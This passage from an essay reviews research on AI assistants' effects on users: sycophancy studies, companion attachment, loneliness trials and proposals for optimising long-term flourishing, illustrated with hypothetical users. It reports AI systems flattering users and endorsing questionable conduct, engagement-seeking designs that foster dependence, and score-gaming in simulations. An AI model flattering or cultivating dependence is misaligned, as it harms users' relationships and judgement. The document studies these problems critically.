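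An assistant also has more freedom than a feed, which can only choose among things people have already posted. If nobody has written the perfect excuse for Daniel's behaviour towards his brother, a feed can't show him one, but an assistant can write it, using everything he has said about the quarrel. This freedom also makes the assistant harder to audit. Milli could compare Twitter's ranking with a plain list of the newest posts, but a conversation has no obvious equivalent to that list, because every possible reply comes from a model somebody has trained.

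In other ways, assistants start from a better position. People usually come to them with a task, and a good answer may end the visit. A company that sells subscriptions doesn't earn more when Daniel talks for three hours instead of ten minutes, and the extra computing costs it money. If it sells advertising, its incentives are closer to Meta's. Users can also say what they want in ordinary words. Priya can tell an assistant to stop her from cancelling on her friends when she is tired, but she can influence most feeds only by clicking differently or finding the right setting.

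Traps seem less likely as well, at least for assistants that people use as tools. A student who asks an AI to explain a proof has little effect on students who don't, much as with a navigation app. But this would change if teachers or employers came to expect as much work as people can produce with AI. Then someone might use an assistant every day and wish that nobody had one. Companions could also create a trap by keeping people at home. If half of Priya's friends would rather spend Thursday evening talking to an AI, she has fewer people to have dinner with, and she may end up talking to one too.

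The small effects on mood are only mildly reassuring about assistants. They suggest that an engagement-driven product can reach billions of people without making the average user much less happy, at least compared with other things on the same phone. But detecting even that small an effect took an experiment with tens of thousands of people. The experiment lasted six weeks, which is too short to detect changes as slow as Daniel losing his brother over several years or Ines's software replacing the cello over eighteen.

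Many social media users dislike a product they open every day, and they say so to researchers, lawyers and politicians, so they aren't the satisfied population of a contented future. This somewhat supports Shulman's view that people who can still tell something is wrong will try to undo it, although American states didn't get a cap on children's screen time from Meta until 2026. In this respect the users are more like Daniel than Ines. But Milli's method wouldn't detect a problem with a feed that had turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because he would say he wanted every post.

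## What AI assistants and companions have done to the people who use them

In experiments lasting from one conversation to four weeks, researchers have compared people who talked to flattering or friendly AI systems with people who used a blunter system or none. People usually like the flattering version. The effects on the rest of their lives are small and show up more in their relationships than in their moods.

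### One conversation about a quarrel

Assistants take a user's side far more often than people do. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models three collections of messages, and on average the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. (This appears to mean percentage points, since on ordinary requests for advice people endorsed the writer's action 39% of the time and the models' rate was 48 points higher.) One collection described conduct such as lying about when a document was sent, and when the models took a side on these messages, they endorsed the conduct 47% of the time.

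The team had 800 people discuss a conflict of their own and asked 1,605 others to imagine being in the wrong in somebody else's. The second group read a reply that either approved of their conduct or criticised it. Those who read approval rated themselves 43% to 62% higher on being in the right, and 21% to 28% lower on willingness to make amends, than those who read criticism. The differences were smaller for real conflicts, at 25% and 10%, perhaps because people have firmer views about their own quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

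People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced them as much as when they thought a person had written it. A colder, more machine-like tone didn't change their judgements either.

The comparison here was with an assistant that disapproved. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a flattering assistant with a neutral one, using a second program to remove any agreement from the neutral assistant's answers. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a flattering conversation about a conflict didn't make people blame the other person more, or make them worse at seeing that person's point of view, than a neutral conversation did.

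The two teams measured different things, so both results could be right. But much of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may come from the criticism rather than the flattery. If so, a neutral assistant might not have been enough to send Daniel back to his brother. He may have needed something to tell him he was being unfair.

### Three weeks of agreement

In their longest experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering assistant, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship. The team chose situations in which the person might well be making a mistake, so an assistant that agreed could do harm.

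Over the three weeks, people with the flattering assistant rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. The difference is a fifth of a standard deviation, so someone in the middle of the flattering group was less satisfied than about 58% of the neutral group. With no effect, that figure would be 50%. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

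The flattering assistant didn't make people feel significantly less understood by their friends and families. But people in the neutral group felt better understood by the humans in their lives than by the assistant, by 0.56 points, while in the flattering group the gap was only 0.13. The team thinks people had begun to hold their friends to a higher standard. If an assistant seems to grasp Daniel's point at once, a friend who needs it explained twice may start to seem slow. Another of the team's experiments fits this explanation. After one conversation with a flattering assistant, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend or relative understand the same problem, and they felt less need to discuss it further.

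Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so the drop in it still needs to be replicated. The team had named four main outcomes in advance, and only one of them changed. People with the flattering assistant became almost as willing to take a personal problem to it as to their friends and family. They didn't become less humble about their opinions or more inclined to think themselves better than average, and their mood didn't differ from that of people with the other assistants.

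People also chose flattery when they could compare it with other styles. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to keep talking to the flattering assistant, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Nearly half preferred an assistant that didn't flatter them, so there is demand for both kinds.

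### Liking the AI less and wanting it more

A rating given after one conversation may not last. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of one model by strengthening or weakening a pattern in its internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship. The warm versions joked, talked about feelings and claimed to have had experiences, while the cold ones were formal and distant.

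In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people liked the cold versions more than they had at first. But the difference in attachment grew over the month. People with a warm version felt sadder when their conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and became more interested in having an AI companion in future.

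Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. This looks like a mild form of the split between wanting and liking that Robinson and Berridge describe in addiction. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one, one extra person ends up in this group. A slight drift in two ratings over a month was enough to put someone in it, so most of these people were probably far from addicted.

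Warmth had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health after four weeks. The estimate for emotional health was almost exactly zero, and the experiment was large enough that an effect of more than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction is unlikely.

Developers usually collect ratings after a single conversation, when a warm assistant has its biggest advantage. If they waited until the twentieth conversation, they would have much less reason to make the assistant warm. The fading ratings also make the part of Daniel's story where he keeps giving his assistant top marks less likely. If he were like these participants, he would have stopped within weeks, though he might have kept coming back anyway.

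The results of the two longer experiments differ on one point. Participants in Ibrahim's study felt slightly better understood by their assistant as the weeks passed, while those in Kirk's felt less understood. Perhaps people tire of friendliness sooner than they tire of agreement, but this is only a guess, because the experiments also used different models and asked different questions.

### Following the assistant's advice

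An assistant could improve people's lives without changing how they feel about their friends, by giving good advice that they follow. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. They had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed their hobbies.

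Two to three weeks later, 75% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the assistant's advice. The assistant had also given suggestions to the hobby group, and about 60% of them said they had followed those. People weren't noticeably more cautious about important decisions. More than 60% said they took the advice even when it would have serious consequences.

The advice was rarely dangerous. A filter the team had added caught potentially harmful content in 0.09% of the assistant's messages. But discussing a problem didn't make people measurably happier than discussing a hobby. Those who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on wellbeing than the hobby group immediately after the conversation, and the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, but this was just as true of advice about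 hobbies. Those who followed advice may have been more willing to change something in their lives.

One conversation is a weak test of whether advice works. Someone who takes an assistant's suggestion to see a doctor about a sore knee might be no happier after three weeks but much better off after six months. And because everyone in the experiment talked to an AI, the results can't show whether either conversation was better than none.

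### Companions and loneliness

Many people try a companion app because they are lonely, and it seems to help for a short time. Moen's (2026) review *do ai companions make loneliness worse*, on an app maker's website, reports that in short experiments a session with an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person.

It is less clear that the relief lasts. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Chatting had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, although a trial of this size could easily miss an effect as small as the one on social satisfaction in Ibrahim's experiment. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, which counts against the view that companions are unusually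 addictive.

The best evidence of a benefit over several weeks comes from Flourish, an app designed to improve wellbeing. Its chatbot asks students how they are feeling and suggests an activity, such as complimenting someone or taking a walk. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to use the app for six weeks or join a waiting list. By the end, the students with the app reported positive feelings 0.33 standard deviations higher than those on the waiting list. Their sense of belonging had also grown more, and their loneliness had fallen slightly faster. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

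The students on the waiting list had nothing new to do, so some of the improvement may come from taking part in anything at all. The researchers measured about 15 outcomes, and most of the favourable results only just reached statistical significance. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third owns shares in it. Still, the benefit is plausible, partly because the app encourages people to spend time with one another, as Daniel's assistant could have done by suggesting that he ring his brother.

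To study periods longer than a few weeks, researchers have mostly had to rely on surveys. The psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. According to Moen, people who used chatbots more for company tended to become lonelier, and lonelier people tended to turn to chatbots more. The Star reported this in *Lonely?* (2026) under a headline saying that chatbots will make people lonelier, which is more than such a study can show. Following the same people for a year helps establish which change came first, and Folk and Dunn also tracked major life events, but something they didn't measure could still have caused both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

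*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. The survey found that 33% had used AI as a companion, and that those who had were lonelier, but it can't show which came first. Gallup's researchers warn that lonely people may seek out AI, that AI may affect people's social lives, or that other circumstances may explain the link. About 93% of everyone surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who used AI as a companion weren't cut off from others. In most countries, the most common rating for an AI companion was middling.

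The survey also found that young people who scrolled through videos when they felt lonely rated it about as helpful as others rated seeing a friend. But people with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often. A developer who asked only how much each remedy had helped would conclude that videos were as good as friends, and would miss the difference in how often people felt lonely.

### Two weeks without AI

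In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of AI by taking it away from 625 American ChatGPT users. They blocked more than thirty AI assistants, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. Most participants had used AI mainly to get things done, and only about 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

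The people who spent two weeks without AI became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the others, and they saw more people in person. Their mood, general wellbeing and working hours didn't change significantly. When asked how their social lives had changed, about 8% mentioned turning to other people for help or company that they would normally have got from AI. Asking a colleague for help may take longer than asking ChatGPT, but it might also lead to the two spending time together.

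An assistant may leave people with less company even if it never flatters them or acts like a friend. Comparisons between two kinds of assistant could not have detected this effect, because a neutral assistant also answers questions that people might otherwise have asked each other, such as how to fix a spreadsheet.

The participants knew they were giving up AI, and had agreed to it for $40 a week. Some may have made a special effort to see people, or reported the improvement they thought the researchers wanted. The difference in loneliness was larger two weeks after the experiment, at 0.16, but only 442 of the 625 people answered that survey. The experiment was too small to settle whether giving up AI affects mood. It would probably have missed an effect as small as the 0.06 that Allcott and colleagues found when people left Facebook.

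### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, many users publicly asked the company to bring back GPT-4o, whose most flattering update it had withdrawn that spring. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Gives Advice* that these users praised the old model's tone and personality.

The users who preferred GPT-4o may have been right that it was better for some purposes, even if they were also attached to being flattered. Kumar and colleagues took 50 posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline and showed people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and fitness coaches, four anonymous replies to each post. These raters preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did slightly better. They also preferred both models to the most upvoted human replies, and the models' lead grew when the raters considered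 which advice would do the most good in the long run.

This is evidence in favour of AI advice, since the raters had no personal stake in hearing that they were right. But the raters were only predicting the long-term benefit, and the experiment didn't follow anyone to see whether they became more disciplined. A post about getting up earlier also doesn't involve a second person whose side of the story is missing.

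Protests like these are hard to interpret, because people object to losing a drug they depend on as well as a good doctor. A survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant social or emotional interactions with AI, and that some of them would be unhappy to lose it. At thirty-five, Daniel would have been one of them. We would learn more from how GPT-4o's admirers were doing six months later than from how upset they were that week.

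### From a few weeks to twenty years

Most of these experiments used models from 2024, mainly GPT-4o, and it isn't clear how newer ones would change the results. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for warmth and found that scores rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. By 2025, the typical model was a little over halfway from the team's unaltered model to the version that made people most attached. The team also gave some participants an AI that remembered past conversations, as newer assistants do, and this had little effect on their attachment and none on their wellbeing.

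The experiments also reveal little about people in a crisis. Researchers have to protect their participants, so they add filters and avoid the most dangerous subjects. Families have sued AI companies over the deaths of young users, and an average across thousands of healthy adults can't show how often an assistant contributes to a death.

Much of Daniel's story appears in these results in a milder form, including the high ratings and the reluctance to apologise. The experiments were too short to test its ending, in which Daniel, at fifty, wishes that something had argued with him. We can't extrapolate that far from the short-term results either. If people's satisfaction with their social lives kept falling by 0.19 points every three weeks, it would drop from 5.7 to about 2.4 within a year, and someone would surely have noticed, so the effect probably levels off.

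Small influences can matter more when they affect a few important decisions. Suppose Daniel has three serious quarrels with his brother in twenty years, and each one ends the relationship unless he apologises. If he apologises 75% of the time, as people did in their letters after criticism, the relationship has a 42% chance of surviving all three. At 50%, the rate among people who had received approval, the chance is about 13%. The real difference is probably smaller, since writing a letter for an experiment is easier than apologising to a brother, and few people have an adviser who criticises them every time. A survey of how Daniel felt would miss the effect in most months, because he wouldn't be quarrelling with anyone.

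## Whether AI can serve people's long-term good without imposing it

At fifty, Daniel wishes something had argued with him. Developers who want to build an assistant that would have argued with him must decide when it should argue and whose idea of Daniel's good it should use. Critics of a contented future think systems trained on approval will deprive people of much of what makes their lives good. Anti-paternalists fear that the alternative is software that pressures billions of people into somebody else's idea of a good life.

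Several researchers have proposed ways to avoid both, and we can compare them by asking what each would do for a man called Owen, who started talking to a companion app after his divorce. He talks to it for half an hour every night, mostly about whether anyone will want him again. It comforts him, and he gives it top ratings. He saw friends twice a week in January and twice a month by June, but his answers to a loneliness questionnaire were the same in both months.

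Owen's ratings would look the same whether he is drifting into a life he will hate or is relieved to see less of friends he found tiring.

### Training on regret

Anderson and colleagues want AI companies to offer at least one mode trained for users' long-term good, alongside the ordinary assistant. Users would choose whether to turn it on and which role it plays. As a concierge, it would do what they ask. As a collaborator, it would think problems through with them, and as a coach, it would challenge them when something important is at stake. If it pushed back, it would briefly explain why, using the evidence or something they have said they want. Users could overrule it, change their goals or switch modes.

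Developers would train this mode on delayed outcomes, such as whether people regret what they did or have made progress towards their goals. Anderson and colleagues give an example close to Owen's, in which someone keeps asking for reassurance about a possible partner's mixed signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer the first time. If the person hears it every night for weeks, it can delay an honest look at the relationship, but a rating of any single answer would not reflect that delay.

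The way to train for later outcomes that takes the least work is to score each reply for things that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone live with uncertainty or see another person's side. Comparing whole histories and preferring those that end with less regret takes the most. A method between these two uses a second program to predict the outcome. Suppose the program predicts a 50% chance that Owen will be glad of tonight's conversation in three months. The prediction falls to 45% after a reply that only reassures him, then rises to 60% after one that also asks about his friend Luis. Training can immediately credit the two replies with −5 and +15 points. The credits add up to the last prediction minus the first, so the assistant gains nothing by making the prediction fall and then rise again.

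This helps developers work out which reply deserves the credit, but they still have to decide what counts as a good outcome. Regret is a risky measure, because an assistant could reduce it by convincing Owen that his friends were never much good. The assistant could also improve his progress towards his goals by suggesting easier ones.

In the mode that Anderson and colleagues describe, the assistant would also look for patterns such as repeated reassurance-seeking. It could slow the conversation down, tell Owen what it had noticed and ask whether he wanted it to take a different role. If he had said in January that he wanted to keep up with his friends, it could remind him. If he told it to drop the subject, it would. Few anti-paternalists could object to this, but the assistant does none of it unless Owen turns the mode on.

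### Asking before judging

Lehman tried an earlier version of this idea in *Machine Love*, borrowing four parts of love from the psychologist Erich Fromm: care, responsibility, respect and knowledge. The software has to act in ways that help a person grow, but it doesn't need to feel love or pretend to.

For care, Lehman gave a language model a written log of the simulated agent's activities in the grid world and asked whether a thoughtful friend would think the agent was growing. The model's answer was consistently no for an agent that spent 280 minutes at a time on social media. But some people benefit from long hours online, so Lehman added a second kind of agent that behaved the same way but had found a supportive community of artists. The model wrongly classified this agent as doing badly too.

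Lehman then let the system ask the agents how they felt, a step meant to show responsibility and respect. It could now reliably tell the two kinds of agent apart. This is encouraging for Owen, whose behaviour also has two possible explanations. But the agents were played by another language model, with instructions describing how each one felt about social media, so their answers accurately reflected whether it was doing them good. Owen may not know, and if he says he's fine, a system that defers to his account will leave things as they are.

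Knowledge might help with this. In another of Lehman's simulations, a language model read diaries about a relationship and detected with 99.6% accuracy whether a partner had become contemptuous. A person can miss a change like that while living through it. But a language model also wrote the diaries, and Lehman describes them as often overdramatic, so contempt would be harder to detect in real ones.

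Lehman would rather use AI to bring lonely people together than give them AI companions. For Owen, that might mean an app that finds him a five-a-side football team, and he would need the app less if it worked.

### Letting people write their own guidance

Laukkonen and colleagues put more weight on who decides what flourishing is. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which people authorise a system to help them act in line with their deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets the goals. Owen could write, "Help me stay close to my friends, even when I don't feel like it." Another user could ask for a system that just follows instructions.

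They reject training on a single score for flourishing, and suggest several measures of whether an assistant is helping someone grow or making them dependent. One is whether it helps people finish a task while teaching them to do it without help. By that measure, Owen's companion should be making him better at getting through a bad night by himself or at ringing Luis, and it is failing if he needs it as much in June as he did in January.

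Few people would write all their own instructions, so Laukkonen and colleagues imagine a market in ready-made packages. A parent might buy one from an educational charity, and a community might set rules for the AI systems its members use. People could leave a package they disliked. Such a market would stop one company from setting the values for everyone, but it could also lead sellers to compete for approval again. A package called "Always on Your Side" may sell better than one called "Honest Friend".

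They propose that models resist, when needed, short-term preferences that conflict with the long-term goals people have stated. They leave open the hardest question, which is what should happen if an AI system's view of someone's long-term good conflicts with that person's own. Owen made both the January instruction and the June request to be left alone. Following the instruction treats his earlier self as the authority, while following the request makes the instruction nearly useless.

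### Putting a number on flourishing

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, want companies and governments to judge AI by its effects on six kinds of wellbeing: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. They would weight the six scores and add them up to get F, then compare the change in F with what it cost:

return on flourishing = change in F / resources invested

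Suppose six months with the companion app raise its users' average emotional score from 5.5 to 6.4 and lower their relational score from 6.2 to 5.6, and nothing else changes. With equal weights, F rises by (0.9 − 0.6)/6 = 0.05, so the return is positive. But Ruan and colleagues also require that no important score fall below a minimum agreed beforehand. If the minimum for relationships is 6, the app fails and the company has to redesign it.

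The result depends on noticing the loss. Ruan and colleagues point out that a person whose loneliness score hasn't changed may still be spending fewer hours with loved ones or have fewer people to call when ill. They would therefore combine surveys with records of what people do. Such records would show the change in Owen's life that his questionnaire didn't, but somebody would have to track how often he sees his friends.

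They also suggest that AI systems could eventually aim at a mixture of profit, Π, and flourishing:

R = αΠ + βF

The choice of α and β can decide which version of the companion scores higher. Suppose a clinging version would score 10 for profit and −2 for flourishing, and one that encourages people to go out would score 7 and 1. The clinging version gets the higher total whenever α is larger than β. Ruan and colleagues want the people affected to help set the weights, and they say the score isn't ready to be used as a reward for training AI.

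Owen wouldn't have a personal right to overrule the result, but nobody would be telling him how to live, because the test restricts what the company may sell. If he liked the clinging version and knew what it was doing, he could still object that he had lost it because of other people's averages.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

The largest developers have written down how their assistants should treat people. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training, describes the values it wants its Claude models to have. In the January 2026 version, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues say Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. They accept people relying on Claude in ways those people would endorse on reflection. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it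 cares about the person having other good sources of it.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In October 2025, the company added a section to discourage replies that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. A year later it reorganised the document around five values, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Another is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected.

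Owen might decide, after careful thought, that he is happy to lean on a companion for the rest of his life. His reliance would then be acceptable under Anthropic's test of what people would endorse. But if he were also becoming less able to cope without the companion, it would be doing badly by OpenAI's standard of agency, which concerns people's ability to act for themselves.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Owen's case is difficult because comforting him is right on most nights. OpenAI also reminds people to take a break during long sessions, but that does little for someone who has a short session every night.

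Neither document offers a measure of people's long-term good to use instead of approval. Developers rely on the model to judge what is good for the person, then train it towards the judgements they want. A model could learn to end every reply with "I hope you have friends you can talk to", which might satisfy a grader even if Owen stopped reading it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution.

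The companies also keep the final say over the text. Anthropic credits outside reviewers and several Claude models with helping to write the constitution. Laukkonen and colleagues report that OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of the Spec where respondents disagreed with it, though it rejected some of their proposals. Owen can tell ChatGPT what he wants, but only within limits set by OpenAI and the developer of the app he is using. If that developer earns more when he comes back every night, the developer's instructions may affect him more than anything in the Spec.

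### If the score becomes the target

Any of these measures could fail as the five-star rating did. Lehman ran a simulation in which a program kept redesigning the grid to hold the agent's attention for longer. At first, the agent also met more of its needs. Then the program filled the grid with attractive squares that met the agent's need for belonging very slowly, which held its attention even longer but reduced its flourishing. When the program optimized for flourishing instead, flourishing rose, but only because Lehman had given the program a perfect measure of it, which nobody has for people.

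A flourishing score also reflects its designers' values. Ruan and colleagues list divorce rates and birth rates among the useful indicators of relational wellbeing. A low divorce rate may mean that marriages are happy, or that unhappy people can't leave them. Owen's divorce would lower his country's score even if it greatly improved his life. Ruan and colleagues also include the share of people who practise mindfulness, though many people live well without it. A system that pursued numbers like these for a billion people would be pushing them towards one group's idea of a good life, even if each push was gentle.

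One answer is to keep surveys of users' lives out of training and use them only to decide whether to change the product, so that the assistant has no direct incentive to influence the answers. Anderson and colleagues would use follow-up surveys only for evaluation at first, but would later train on those that prove valid, which gives up much of this protection. Even without that training, a company that keeps adjusting its product until the survey results look good is still optimizing for the survey, though more slowly.

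This objection applies most strongly to a single number that a powerful system tries to raise as far as possible, and less strongly to a minimum standard. An app that has to stop its users' friendships from collapsing doesn't need an exact account of how good friendship is. Measuring only approval doesn't avoid the problem, because companies already optimize for ratings and return visits, which are worse guides to how Owen's life is going.

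### If the people who need help say no

An optional mode respects people's choices, but the problem it would help with may also keep them from turning it on. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, more than half the participants chose to keep talking to the flattering assistant. Owen goes to his companion for comfort, and at eleven at night he is unlikely to look through the settings for something that will challenge him.

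Suppose 1,000 people talk to an AI companion every night, and 200 of them are losing friendships they will want back. If the new mode is off by default and 5% of those 200 turn it on, it reaches 10 of them. If it is on by default and 60% of them leave it on, it reaches 120. But if 70% of the other 800 also leave it on, the assistant will ask 560 people about a problem they don't have.

Whether that tradeoff is fair depends on what the mode does. If it asks once a month, "You used to mention Luis a lot. Do you want me to keep bringing him up?", the 560 lose a few seconds, which seems easy to justify as a default. Refusing to comfort people until they have rung a friend seems harder to justify, because some of them will have a much worse night and a few may have nobody to ring.

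Anderson and colleagues don't recommend turning the mode on by default, but they accept that labels and defaults steer people even when everything is optional, and they want someone to audit those labels and defaults. Companies could also ask everyone to choose when they sign up. Owen might well have chosen the coach in January, when he still missed his friends. That would be his own decision, provided he could easily change it later.

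Some people would still say no every time. If Owen understands what is happening and keeps choosing comfort, an optional mode can't help him, and its supporters have to accept that. The remaining ways to protect him are to restrict what companies may build or to make going out more appealing.

### Which of the four lives would change

The proposals would do different things for Daniel, Ines and Tomas:

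| | Daniel's flattering assistant | Ines's changed wants | Tomas's controlled mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Probably prevented, if he turns the mode on | Prevented only if the software keeps her original goal | Not prevented, since he reports no regret |
| Lehman | Perhaps prevented, if he describes his life accurately | Not prevented, since she says the games are good for her | Not prevented |
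| Laukkonen and colleagues | Probably prevented, if he asks for honest guidance | Perhaps prevented, by checking what she is learning to do | Prevented only if he chooses a system that won't deceive him |
| Ruan and colleagues | Perhaps prevented, by records of lost contact | Probably not prevented | Perhaps prevented, by records of real contact |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies | Prevented, if training succeeds | Unclear | The forged letters prevented, if training succeeds |

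Daniel is the easiest to help because he has goals of his own that his assistant is failing to serve. He wants a restaurant, and a coach could ask what he had done about it this year. The quarrel with his brother is harder to help with, since Daniel may not regret it until much later. Anderson and colleagues would also train the assistant against harming other people, so it would have a reason to mention his brother's side even if Daniel never asked.

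A rule about honesty may help Tomas more than a measure of wellbeing, because his cheerful answers hide the problem from any survey. An assistant that won't deceive him can't write letters in his daughter's name. The rule doesn't require a theory of what makes his life go well, and an anti-paternalist can support it. But it wouldn't stop the apartment from giving him his daily drug if he knew about it and wanted it.

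Ines is the hardest case. None of the six scores that Ruan and colleagues propose measures skill or achievement, so a happy composer of short games with good friends and steady finances would do well on all of them. A system that tracks her goals will follow her from the cello to the games unless it keeps a record of what she wanted at twelve. With that record, it could show her and her parents the change when she is thirteen and can still easily go back to the cello. Testing what she can play without the software would also show that her cello playing had stopped improving. But somebody has to decide at the start that her first wish deserves this protection, because some childhood wishes, such as a five-year-old's wish to be a princess, don't.

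None of the proposals should change much for Marta. An assistant might ask once whether she misses carving, and she would say no and go back to her cards. But if a later version of the flourishing score included a minimum for achievement, her assistant could fail its test because of how she likes to spend her evenings, and its developer would then have a reason to make it keep asking.
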